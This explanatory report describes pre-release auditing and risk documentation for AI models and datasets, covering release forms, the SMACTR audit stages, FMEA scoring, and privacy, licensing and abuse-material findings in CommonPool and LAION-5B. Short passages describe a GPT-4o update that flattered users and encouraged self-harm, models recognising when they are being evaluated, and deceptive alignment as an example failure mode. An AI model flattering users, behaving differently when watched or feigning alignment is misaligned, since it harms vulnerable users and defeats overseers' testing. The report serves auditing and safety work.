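# Pre-release auditing and risk documentation for AI models, datasets and research artefacts

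## What a pre-release audit is

A pre-release audit is a planned check of an AI model, dataset or other research artefact, completed before its makers decide whether to release it. An artefact can be a trained model, training data, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), code, prompts or experiment logs. Release means making the artefact available to anyone outside the team that built it, free or paid, to a few partners or to everyone. The auditor compares the artefact with the makers' written claims, a written rule or a written list of harms it might cause. The makers may then release it, release it in a narrower form, fix something and test again, or drop the plan.

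Deployment, a separate step, means using a model in a particular product or setting, for particular users. A clinic that builds a downloaded model into its booking system deploys that model, and the people who released it may never hear of the clinic.

### Forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options for releasing an AI system on a scale with six positions, from fully closed to fully open. At the closed end, nobody outside the developer can use the system or perhaps even knows that it exists. In a staged release, the developer widens access over a set period and looks for problems between stages, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. A hosted service runs on the developer's machines, and people use it through a web page or an app. An API (application programming interface) connects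 other companies' software to a hosted model, sometimes with the option to fine-tune it, which means training it further on the customer's own examples. At the next position, people can download the model's weights, the numbers that it learns in training and that determine its behaviour. A fully open release adds the training data, code and documentation.

Datasets and papers fit this scale less neatly. A team can publish a dataset as files or as a list of web addresses. The image collection LAION-5B was published as web addresses with captions, so the pictures stay on other people's servers. A paper may come with training code and settings, which Solaiman counts among the riskier components to publish because others can repurpose them.

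| Form of release | What outsiders get | What the releaser can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service or API | Answers from a model on the developer's machines | Patch it, restrict it, monitor use, restore an older version, switch it off |
| Open weights | A copy of the model | Stop distributing it and offer a better version; existing copies keep working |
| Dataset as files | A copy of the data | Take down the download page and ask holders to delete their copies |
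| Dataset as a list of links | Addresses, and whatever they still lead to | Correct or remove the list; site owners can delete the content itself, but not copies that people have already saved |
| Paper with code, prompts or logs | A method and the means to repeat it | Correct or retract the paper; readers keep the method |

The right-hand column shows the main reason to audit before release rather than after it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. That August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written. If a similar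 fault had been found in that model, OpenAI could have released a corrected version but could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

Removing weights from a hosting site hinders casual misusers, but a determined person can still find a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts. Developers also cannot monitor private copies, notice a pattern of abuse or trace an incident to its source, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists this among the misuse risks of open weights. Because release is irreversible, every action before it matters more, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

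The European Union's AI Act distinguishes withdrawal from recall. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines withdrawal as stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as getting back or disabling a system that deployers already have. A developer of open weights can carry out a limited form of withdrawal but cannot recall copies that others already have.

Hosted release is safer in this respect only while the weights stay private. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release. An auditor therefore still has to ask how well the developer guards the weights, even if the model will be hosted only.

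### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard, harm and risk, words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. *Understanding risk assessment*, a beginner's guide from IOSH, a professional body for workplace safety, uses the example of a wet floor. The wet floor is a hazard, something that could cause harm. The harm is the damage done, such as a broken wrist. The risk combines how likely that harm is with how bad it would be. Blocking off the floor reduces the risk but leaves the hazard in place, while mopping it removes both.

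Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, apply the distinction between hazard and risk to language models. A model's tendency to produce false statements is a hazard wherever people use it, but the risk may be high when somebody asks for political information and perhaps low when somebody is writing fiction. For example, a voter who believes an invented polling date may miss the election, while a novelist given the same sentence probably wanted something invented.

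Auditors often rate a risk by its severity and its likelihood. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example of a model whose text carries bias that hurts some groups or favours others. It rates the severity as "critical", since incitement or discrimination could injure several people, and the likelihood as "occasional", which covers probabilities between one in a thousand and one in ten. These ratings are illustrative and not based on measurements, but they show that an auditor has to estimate severity and likelihood as well as list the harms a model might cause.

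A safeguard that justifies a low risk rating for a hosted model may not justify one once the same model is available for download. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who holds the weights can trivially switch off a filter that blocks harmful answers. Such a filter leaves the hazard in the model, whereas keeping dangerous material out of the training data comes closer to removing it.

A serious objection to rating risks before release is that a risk depends on a use, and a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, most still unknown on release day. Khlaaf argues that the number of applications makes risk intractable to evaluate unless the operating conditions are defined. The proposed remedy, borrowed from self-driving cars, is an "operational design domain", a written description of the conditions in which the system should work properly. Trail of Bits, the security firm where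 Khlaaf then worked, made the same point to the US government in response to a request for comments on AI accountability. Medicine has long defined conditions of use in this way. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) observe in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that the same algorithm could identify cats or tumours, with drastically different risks.

This objection seems right about any certificate that calls a model "low risk" without saying for what. It is a weaker objection to pre-release auditing itself. A developer can state the uses it intends and the misuse it can reasonably foresee (the AI Act defines both terms), have auditors check those, and give the findings to deployers, who know their own settings and can assess the remaining risks. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, which focuses on the most capable models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also expect that audits of developers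 will need to work alongside separate assessments in each high-risk setting.

### Evaluations, audits and records

A pre-release audit is a judgement of whether the evidence supports a developer's claims about a system due for release. Evaluation results are one piece of that evidence. Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot will not recommend doses of prescription drugs. In an evaluation, a tester sends the chatbot 500 questions about doses and counts the refusals. An auditor then asks whether the questions resemble what patients actually type, whether the tested version is the one due for release, whether the developer ran other tests without reporting them, and whether the refusal rate is high enough to support the claim.

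Brundage and colleagues roughly define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. In their terms, verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, and an audit is a systematic process in which a qualified party examines evidence to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that an organisation meets the applicable standards. The software engineering standard that Raji and colleagues cite similarly defines an audit as an independent check of conformance to criteria such as regulations, plans and specifications.

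*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses "audit" more broadly, for any formal evaluation that an organisation carries out systematically, inside or outside the developer and before or after release. The narrower sense is more useful for a release decision because a system can't fail an evaluation that has no pass criteria. Trail of Bits also favours the narrower sense, and wants auditors to measure a system against verifiable claims about what it should do rather than against narrow benchmarks.

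An audit also differs from quality assurance, which checks whether a product works. Raji and colleagues give the example of a power plant that produces electricity reliably while polluting its surroundings. An AI system can likewise pass every engineering test and still cause harm, so somebody has to look for the harm separately.

Test results give an auditor useful but limited evidence about a model's safety. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes found safety problems before release and the developers then fixed them. These cases are good evidence that early testing can help, but they do not show what the testers missed. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research called it "very difficult" to learn much from such tests beyond the specific settings in which evaluators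 run them. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned that models increasingly recognise when somebody is watching them. An auditor who relies on test scores has to allow for these weaknesses in the conclusion.

Documentation is the written record of what the makers know and what the auditors found, usually in a fixed format so that readers can compare artefacts and notice gaps. Other industries treat this record as part of the product. Under US rules, medical device makers must keep a design history file containing evidence that they followed the required steps. Documentation can exist without an audit, however, so a completed form does not show that anyone checked the entries.

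A pre-release audit can be internal or third-party. Internal auditors work for the organisation that built the artefact, so they can see training data and intermediate versions of a model, and they can start while the design is still open to change. Raji and colleagues argued for internal auditing in 2020 because outsiders could usually only query a finished product, and tended to do so after it had already hurt people. But an internal auditor's employer wants to launch, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Third-party auditors escape that pressure in principle, but they depend on the developer for access and time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

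### Where the practices came from

Early audits of algorithms came largely from journalists and academics, who tested systems already on the market. One found that facial analysis software had very different error rates for darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Around the same time, researchers began asking the makers of datasets and models to write down what they knew at the outset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues circulated *Datasheets for Datasets* in 2018, and a journal published it in 2021. A datasheet describes how a dataset was made, what it contains and what people should use it for. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced the model card, a short document on one model's intended uses, training, test results and limitations.

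Gebru and Mitchell also co-authored the 2020 paper by Raji and colleagues that set out SMACTR, a framework for internal audits before launch. Developers later began publishing system cards, longer reports that cover a model together with the safeguards around it. In 2023 Derczynski and colleagues introduced RiskCards, each a structured record of one risk. They reasoned that a model card covers a single model, but many models share the same risks, so each record could be reused. In 2025 Staufer and colleagues proposed the audit card, which records how an audit was done, after finding that most evaluation reports left out details such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues added four assurance levels, which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

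### What the auditor has to find out

An auditor needs to know exactly what will be released. A developer may publish the weights but hold back the data, or release a version slightly different from the one the testers saw. Staufer and colleagues want reports to name the version tested and state which later changes would make the findings obsolete.

Auditors also consider to whom the artefact will be released. The formal answer, "anyone", can mislead. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish release, which makes a component available, from access, which determines whether people can really use it. They calculated that running Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines took at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors. Small models derived from DeepSeek's R1, also open-weight, could run on a personal computer. Both were publicly available,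 but far more people could use the small models, whether to do good or harm.

A pre-release audit should identify what could go wrong and for whom, including people who never use the artefact, such as those whose photographs ended up in a dataset. It should also record what was checked, how, and what was left out. A reader told only that a model "underwent extensive testing" learns none of this.

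In practice, developers make most release decisions, as Solaiman noted in 2023, and they were still making those that NPR described in September 2026. Trail of Bits argues that legislatures and regulators should help set the level of acceptable risk, because the public bears that risk. Audit results can be ambiguous, so Raji and colleagues consider it critical to identify the people within a company who can act on them. An internal audit can inform a decision to abandon the product.

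## The stages of an audit

The SMACTR framework, from Raji and colleagues, divides an internal audit into five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Auditors work alongside the product team while the system is in development, and each stage produces documents that they use later.

The paper illustrates the stages with an invented software consultancy, Company X, which has adopted five principles: transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. One client wants a tool that screens for child abuse. The other, a photo booth company called Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., wants a model that detects a smile and triggers the camera. The booth is the more instructive project because it looks harmless and the auditors still find reasons to change it.

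### Scoping and mapping

In scoping, the auditors establish what the product is for and what standards it has to meet, and they do little work on the system itself. The product team supplies a requirements document and a statement of the principles that apply. The auditors look at similar products, inside the company and elsewhere, and then write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. The ethical review covers who the product will affect and how. The social impact assessment describes the possible harms and rates their severity in the product's particular setting.

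Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review, since developers build in assumptions they don't notice. They also suggest asking reviewers, after a first judgement, whether they might come to regret it. At this stage, the worst harm from the booth seems to be annoying or excluding customers, while errors by the screening tool could lead to a child's death or the separation of a family.

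If a company skips scoping, its auditors have nothing to compare their results with. They might learn that the smile detector is 95% accurate without knowing whether that is good enough or which people the errors affect.

In the mapping stage, the auditors list who worked on the system and what each person did, review the existing design records and draw a diagram of the system, which matters most when several models feed into one product. They also interview engineers and managers to learn about choices that don't show up in test scores, including ones that make sense on their own but can combine badly. For example, an engineer who tunes the booth to miss fewer smiles will probably make it fire more often at people who aren't smiling, and somebody should decide which error is worse.

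During the mapping stage, the auditors realise that the booth's failures would mainly affect people with autism, people from cultures with different norms about smiling, and people who want another kind of photograph.

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) illustrates what auditors lose without this stage. The paper reports an outside audit of the social network X, done with only part of the code and no access to engineers or undisclosed settings. The audit produced an inventory of dead ends, which the paper describes as what mapping and artifact collection yield without that access.

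### Failure mode and effects analysis

During mapping, the auditors also begin a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method engineers use in aerospace, car manufacturing and medical devices. A team draws a process step by step and asks how each step could fail, why, and what would happen next. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes the usual version, in which the team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. A 10 for difficulty of detection means that nobody is likely to notice the failure in time. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and deals with the highest-scoring failures first.

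Here is how an analysis of the photo booth might look, with invented failures and scores:

| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera ignores the smiles of older customers | 7 | 6 | 7 | 294 |
| The camera fires while customers are still talking | 3 | 9 | 8 | 216 |
| Someone steals face images stored in the booth | 9 | 2 | 9 | 162 |

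Following this ranking, the auditors would first test the model on photographs of older people, then on people talking, and would examine the booth's storage last, if time allowed. But that order puts a nuisance ahead of the theft of people's face data. It could also change with a small difference in scoring. If the team had given the theft a 3 for likelihood instead of a 2, its number would be 243 and it would move into second place.

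Multiplying the scores is a problem because, as Shebl and colleagues explain, they are ordinal. An 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no fixed meaning. A failure with a severity of 3 and other scores of 8 and 8 gets the same product, 192, as one with a severity of 8 and other scores of 3 and 8, although the second is far more severe. Raising the severity by one point adds 64 to the first product but only 24 to the second. The scale also has large gaps, since only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur.

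In real analyses too, a less severe failure can rank above a more severe one. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a UK centre, the top-ranked failure was coaching a patient's breathing when the patient didn't need it, with a severity of 5 and a risk priority number of 400. Overriding a failed dose check had a severity of 9 but a risk priority number of 360. The scores were also unreliable. Before the raters met to agree on scores, they differed by more than five points on at least one scale for 17 of the 34 original failures.

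The car industry has largely given up the multiplied risk priority number. American and German industry bodies replaced it with "action priority" in a joint handbook published in April 2019, according to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)*. The team still scores the same three factors, but then looks up the combination in a table that gives a high, medium or low priority, with severity weighted most heavily. Komatina, Marinković and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing PFMEA Decision-Making*, applied both methods to a sewing line for car upholstery and found a medium-priority failure with a higher risk priority number than a high-priority one.

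Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) adapted SMACTR for medical AI in *The medical algorithmic audit*. They keep the number but use it only to rank risks against each other, and they warn against treating it as a measure of safety or setting a pass mark. That seems a reasonable compromise for a small team, provided the team also reviews every high-severity failure separately, however low its number.

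Better calculations don't help with failures that nobody lists. Shebl and colleagues asked two hospital teams to analyse how staff prescribed, gave and monitored two antibiotics, then compared the results with three years of incident reports. Nine of the 22 relevant incidents were of kinds the teams had not identified. Seven of those nine were missed doses, the most common problem in the reports. The sample was small and staff don't report everything, but the result suggests that auditors should check their list against incident records rather than rely on the team's experience alone. The teams did map the process accurately, so the exercise was still useful for understanding it.

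FMEA can also miss harms that occur when every part works. For example, the booth's camera could perform perfectly while a shopping centre uses the smile counts to rate its staff. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), which applies safety engineering methods to text-to-image models, pairs FMEA with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). An analyst using STPA maps who controls each part of a system and what feedback they get, including the people and organisations around it, without estimating the likelihood of individual failures. For the booth, the analyst would ask who can use the smile counts and how Company X would find out. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) also treats the two methods as complementary.

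### Artifact collection and testing

The auditors next use a checklist to collect documents that the product team should already have, such as a datasheet for the training data and a model card. These documents are often missing or scattered between teams. In some companies, the auditors can require engineers to write the missing ones after the fact. Otherwise, the auditors may have to write them themselves.

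The booth's model was trained on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. Its datasheet shows that 77.8% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under, so the auditors have good reason to test the model on older faces. The model card lists another risk, that someone might treat a smile as proof of happiness. Without these documents, the testers would have to guess where the model is weak. Liu and colleagues consider the datasheet more useful to an auditor than the training data, because errors on training data often have little relation to errors in use, and developers are more willing to share a description than the data.

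Testing takes most of the audit team's technical effort. Raji and colleagues want the auditors to follow the priorities from the failure analysis and actively try to make the system fail. For the booth, they would use images designed to confuse the detector. In the worked example, the auditors find that the detector performs worse for some underrepresented groups, which puts the fairness principle at risk. They also flag privacy, because faces are biometric data. They then chart each risk as high, medium or low, using the likelihood from the tests and the severity from the earlier stages, and update the failure analysis with the results. Without testing, the audit file would record only how the makers expected the system to behave.

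It's also worth leaving time to look at errors that nobody predicted. Liu and colleagues describe an audit of a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays and had outscored five radiologists in a reading test. Going through its mistakes one by one, the auditor kept finding patients with abnormal bones or joints, for example from Paget's disease. The auditor then labelled all such cases in the dataset and found an error rate of 50% among them, against 2.5% overall. Liu and colleagues caution that such subgroups are small, and that auditors should confirm any pattern in a larger sample before relying on it.

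### Reflection

In the last stage, the auditors compare the test results with the principles from scoping and decide which principles the product would put at risk. With the engineers, they write a plan that ranks the problems and assigns fixes. They keep the audit's records in a design history file, modelled on those used in the medical device industry, so that somebody can later reconstruct the main decisions. A report summarises the file for the people who have to act on it.

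For the photo booth, auditors might recommend retraining the model on more varied faces and describing a smile as a pose rather than an emotion. The automatic trigger would be off by default, a screen would ask for permission before turning it on, and a notice would explain how the company stores face data. Company X could approve the booth once it met these conditions. The child abuse tool is a harder case, and Raji and colleagues think the company might cancel the project, or stall it while looking further into the ethics and its ability to carry out the fixes.

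Raji and colleagues ask how close the error rates of different groups have to be but leave the question open, noting only that safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk. The best time to set that level is probably during scoping, before anyone has seen a result. A team that sets it later, with a launch date approaching, will be tempted to choose a level that the product already meets.

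### The release decision

A company can release the product as planned, release it with restrictions, delay it or withhold it. The booth with its trigger off by default is a restricted release, and so is a hosted model that only a few hundred testers can use. A company planning to publish a model's weights has fewer restrictions to choose from, and may have to delay a model that it could have offered safely as a hosted service.

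Restrictions can also create problems. Liu and colleagues suggest that a hospital could exclude patients with deformed hips from the fracture detector if further monitoring confirmed the problem. This works only if staff can identify those patients before the model processes the X-ray. Excluding them could also leave them with worse care than other patients.

In SMACTR, the go or no-go decision comes after the audit. The auditors inform it by presenting their findings to the company's leaders and product team and reviewing the plan for fixing problems. Raji and colleagues don't specify who should sign off. It makes sense to name one person who is senior enough to stop the launch and whose bonus doesn't depend on it. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to adopt a framework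 for managing serious risks and describe in it how they allocate responsibility for assessing and reducing them.

The GPT-4o update that flattered users in April 2025 shows that a release decision can be wrong even after a good deal of testing. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that automated tests generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the pre-launch tests measured flattery, so they had no test result to support their concern, and OpenAI launched the update. It later called this "the wrong call". Rolling back the update took about 24 hours.

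OpenAI then committed to treating behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics look good. This is a sensible change. Expert testers will sometimes be wrong and some harmless launches will be delayed, but a delay is usually easy to reverse.

Most audits will leave some findings unresolved on release day. For each one, the audit file should record why the company accepted the risk, who is responsible for it and when they will fix or review it. The company should tell deployers and users about the findings that affect them. Liu and colleagues also recommend reporting errors that a hospital caught in time, because another hospital may not have the same safeguards. For serious findings they suggest a "hard stop", a minimum level of performance agreed beforehand. If the system drops below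 it in use, staff withdraw it immediately.

### When to reopen an audit

An audit covers one version of a system in the conditions that the auditors considered, and either can change. The most obvious change is retraining. Raji and colleagues point out that machine learning mixes its data sources together, so engineers can rarely change one part of a model in isolation. OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" after releasing an update that combined several changes. Each had looked beneficial when the company tested it individually, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have made the model flatter users.

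A system can also change while its model stays the same. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that searches a collection of documents, where an edit to the collection can directly affect the answers. The interface of an outside tool that the system relies on may also change. So may the system's users. If Happy-Go-Lucky sold its booths to passport offices, where people are supposed not to smile, the original scoping documents would be of little use.

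Repeating a full audit after every edit is impractical. Under the Code of Practice, signatories carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, and run lighter tests at trigger points they define in advance, such as elapsed time, training compute or the number of people with access. Poor results or a serious incident can lead to a broader assessment or another full one. Signatories can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still applies. They also review their risk framework every 12 months, or sooner if an incident suggests unacceptable risk, a safeguard becomes much less effective or a model's capabilities change materially.

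### Auditing general-purpose models

SMACTR suits a product like the photo booth, which does one thing for one client. A general-purpose model has no single use to review, so later frameworks start from possible harms. Under the Code of Practice, signatories list the large-scale risks the model could pose, develop scenarios for each, analyse them and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and start again from the first step. They also gather evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as incident databases, forecasts and reviews of the training data for tampering. This evidence should help with the problem Shebl and colleagues found in hospitals, where teams working from their own experience overlooked common failures.

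Researchers have also adapted FMEA to AI. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* extends it beyond the model to data, tools, staff, attackers and governance, and adds planning and action failures for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies it to the process of training a model to behave as people want. Its example failure is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. The cause is training that rewards the model for tricking human reviewers, and the effect is harmful action that nobody asked for.

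That paper rates the severity as catastrophic and the likelihood as low but not zero, and concludes that this justifies significant investment. Multiplying the ratings might suggest the opposite. With 10 for severity, 1 for likelihood and 10 for difficulty of detection, deceptive alignment would score 100, less than half the score of a photo booth that fires too early. Anyone using FMEA for rare disasters needs a method that puts severity first, and even then the likelihood will be little more than a guess.

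Groups of agents are even harder to audit, since failures can arise from their interactions even if each agent passes its own tests. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends testing them in stages, from simulation to deployment, and acknowledges fundamental limits to what can be assessed in advance. For such systems, a restricted first release is part of the testing.

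SMACTR also assumes that a company has an internal audit team and lets it do its job. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out that enforcing such audits depends on the company's goodwill. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety policies that developers of the most capable models had published by late 2025 and found almost no commitment to internal audit. Microsoft scored highest on this, at 50%, for stating that its framework was subject to independent internal audit. It was unclear whether those auditors would examine the AI risks or only check that staff had followed procedure.

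## What to check in a dataset

An auditor can start by checking where a dataset's items came from, what licence covers them, and whether the people who own or appear in them agreed to this use. The auditor then looks for personal data, illegal material, and skewed or demeaning content. After that, the auditor checks whether the dataset overlaps with the test sets researchers use to score models, and whether the makers' own filters worked.

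CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion images with captions, has had unusually thorough audits. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) built it for a contest in choosing training data, described in *DataComp*. They took image addresses from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of the web, together with the "alt text" that describes each image to people who can't see it, and downloaded 16.8 billion pairs. They removed about 19% of these with filters for sexual, obscene or threatening content, then removed pictures that closely resembled test images. They published a table of addresses and captions from the remainder, with a script that downloads the pictures and blurs any faces it detects. By 2025 people had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions 2.2 million times, according to Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*.

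### Provenance and licence

A dataset's licence often covers less than its users assume. CommonPool's CC BY 4.0 licence permits commercial use, but it applies to the table of image URLs and captions, not to the images themselves. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* is a set of 93,695 records of people using a web-scraping tool. Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026) state that their licence covers the processed text, while copyright in the underlying pages stays with the publishers.

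Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, searched the image-text pairs with English captions in a random 1% of CommonPool for copyright notices in the captions, in text visible in the images, and in the metadata that cameras and editing software store in image files. They found 1.22 million images with a notice, which suggests about 122 million in the whole collection. About nine in ten had the notice in the metadata, so an auditor who searched only the captions would have missed most of them. The true number of copyrighted images is much higher, because US copyright protects a photograph whether or not it carries a notice.

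An auditor often cannot find out what terms apply to an image. Many websites store their pictures with a separate hosting company, and CommonPool lists the address of the picture but not of the page that displayed it. The terms of amazonaws.com, for example, don't tell an auditor what terms apply on the site of a photographer who stores files there. Lee and colleagues recommend that curators also publish the page address, which is easy to record during collection but may be impossible to recover later.

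Smaller collections can handle licensing better. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of photographs of data-centre hardware, leaves out any image whose licence forbids redistribution but records its source, so that researchers can fetch it under the original terms.

### Consent and opt-outs

Website owners can object to scraping, the automated bulk copying of content, through their terms of service or through robots.txt, a file that lists which automated visitors may fetch what. Lee and colleagues read the terms of the 50 web domains that supplied the most images and found that about 60% of the images from those domains came from sites whose terms forbid scraping. They also found that 93% of the robots.txt files that mentioned GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, barred it from the entire site, weighting the files by number of images.

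The CommonPool download script unintentionally bypasses these objections. It doesn't identify itself as an AI company's crawler, and when Hong and colleagues examined it, it obeyed opt-out tags on individual images but ignored robots.txt. A site owner could therefore block every AI company's crawler by name and still serve images to someone training a model on CommonPool.

Consent also changes over time. Common Crawl respects robots.txt, but CommonPool uses Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022, before many sites added restrictions on AI. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample in April 2025, 21.4% of the links failed, and in 19% of those failures the site refused access. One site, which supplied about 0.4% of the images, now asks visitors to log in. The dataset doesn't show whether the site already required a login when the curators collected the images. An auditor should test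 a sample of links shortly before release and record the date.

Data about users needs the same scrutiny. Brach and colleagues took their records from usage reports that the scraping tool sent by default. Users could switch the reports off, but nobody asked them whether the company could publish their data. The researchers acknowledge that this is weaker than opt-in consent.

### Personal data

Hong and colleagues examined the smallest published version of CommonPool, a random sample of 12.8 million image-caption pairs, or 0.1% of the whole. They ran software that reads text in images, then passed that text and the captions to Presidio, a Microsoft tool that flags likely personal information. Presidio flagged names in the text of 3.3 million images. Many of its detections were wrong, so the team narrowed the results by keyword, inspected what remained, and counted only the items that a person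 had confirmed.

They found credit cards with security codes, passports, driving licences and US social security numbers. In 142 items, they could link a full name to a sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. Cameras often write coordinates into image files, and about 102,000 images in the sample had a location tag. When the team re-examined 5,000 of these, 28.6% gave a precise position.

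To find résumés, the team searched the text in the images for terms such as "CV" and "cover letter", which found 3,634 images that could still be downloaded. Removing illegible, irrelevant and obviously fake documents left 805. The team then looked for each person online and kept the 168 résumés that shared at least three details, such as job title, city and year of graduation, with a LinkedIn profile or another public source. The sample was a thousandth of CommonPool, so the estimated total is about 168,000 résumés. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts for sampling error, runs from 136,000 to 200,000, and the paper's headline figure of at least 136,000 is its lower end.

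That is probably a large undercount. The search terms were English, and the team excluded most of the 805 legible résumés because it dropped anyone without a public profile. Scaling up from all 805 would give roughly 800,000 résumés, although some might be fakes that nobody spotted.

People who post résumés online do want strangers to read them, but they have employers in mind. Most of the résumés with a traceable date went online before 2022, when few people would have expected an AI company to be interested. Some also gave contact details for referees or the birth dates of the applicant's children, who had no say in the posting.

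Auditors who look for personal data end up handling it. Hong and colleagues kept the images on a secure server and altered the examples in their paper so that readers couldn't search for the originals.

Dataset makers can run a similar scan themselves. Brach and colleagues ran one and found person names in 43.3% of their records, mostly on public pages. They also found text in the format of passwords or access keys in at least 52 records. They did not test whether any of it worked, and they left it in the release until somebody asks for its removal. It's hard to see why they kept it, since deleting 52 of 93,695 records would barely shrink the dataset.

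A dataset can also pass a formal check while containing personal data. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) accompanies a set of machine-written image captions, some of them for images from the DataComp project. The captions may include names or contact details, because the captioning model copies any legible text in an image. Every record still passes the validator for Croissant, a standard format for dataset metadata, because the validator checks the form of the metadata and not the content of the captions.

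### Illegal content and LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B in 2022. Its links, about 5.8 billion of them, also came from Common Crawl, and developers used parts of the dataset to train image generators including Stable Diffusion. LAION warned at the time that the collection was uncurated. It offered a way to extract a "safe" subset, using a classifier that scored how likely each image was to be sexually explicit, but said that this subset might still contain harmful content.

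In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset included child sexual abuse material. He had found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. LAION took the dataset down on 19 December. Messages on its public chat server showed that its leaders had known since 2021 that the dataset might contain such material.

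Thiel explained the method in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, an interview with Hendrix (2023). Someone had told the Observatory about suspicious content after failing to get anyone to act. The first links that Thiel's team tested gave no hits. They then tested the images most likely to be illegal, judging by keywords and by LAION's own scores for explicit content. They sent the links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with fingerprints of known abuse material, and passed any hits to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff could legally look at them. A search for images similar to the confirmed ones produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates to scan.

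The best check would have been to match the images against lists of known abuse material while LAION was assembling the dataset. Thiel thinks this could have removed every known instance, with help from a child safety organisation. LAION relied mainly on its own classifier and a list of forbidden concepts, such as "underage". People who share this material are unlikely to use that word, and being underage is a legal concept that an image model hasn't really learned. LAION could also have used its own explicit-content scores to narrow the search, but didn't realise this. When it investigated in 2024, the overwhelming majority of the matches had scored above 0.99 out of 1.

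Auditors can't look through a dataset for child sexual abuse material as Hong and colleagues did for résumés. Thiel told Hendrix that searching for it is illegal and that anyone who comes across it must report it. His team never downloaded the images to view them, and used outside organisations to confirm the matches. The law also restricts research on filters. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) had to use legal stand-ins because possessing the real material is a crime. A dataset's makers need an arrangement with a child safety organisation before they start downloading, because once they have billions of unscreened images they may already possess illegal ones. Thiel said that nobody was quite sure how the law would treat that.

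Cleaning up afterwards was also awkward, because a public list of deleted links would have been a directory of abuse material. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other pairs at the same time, so that someone comparing the two versions can't tell which links led to abuse material.

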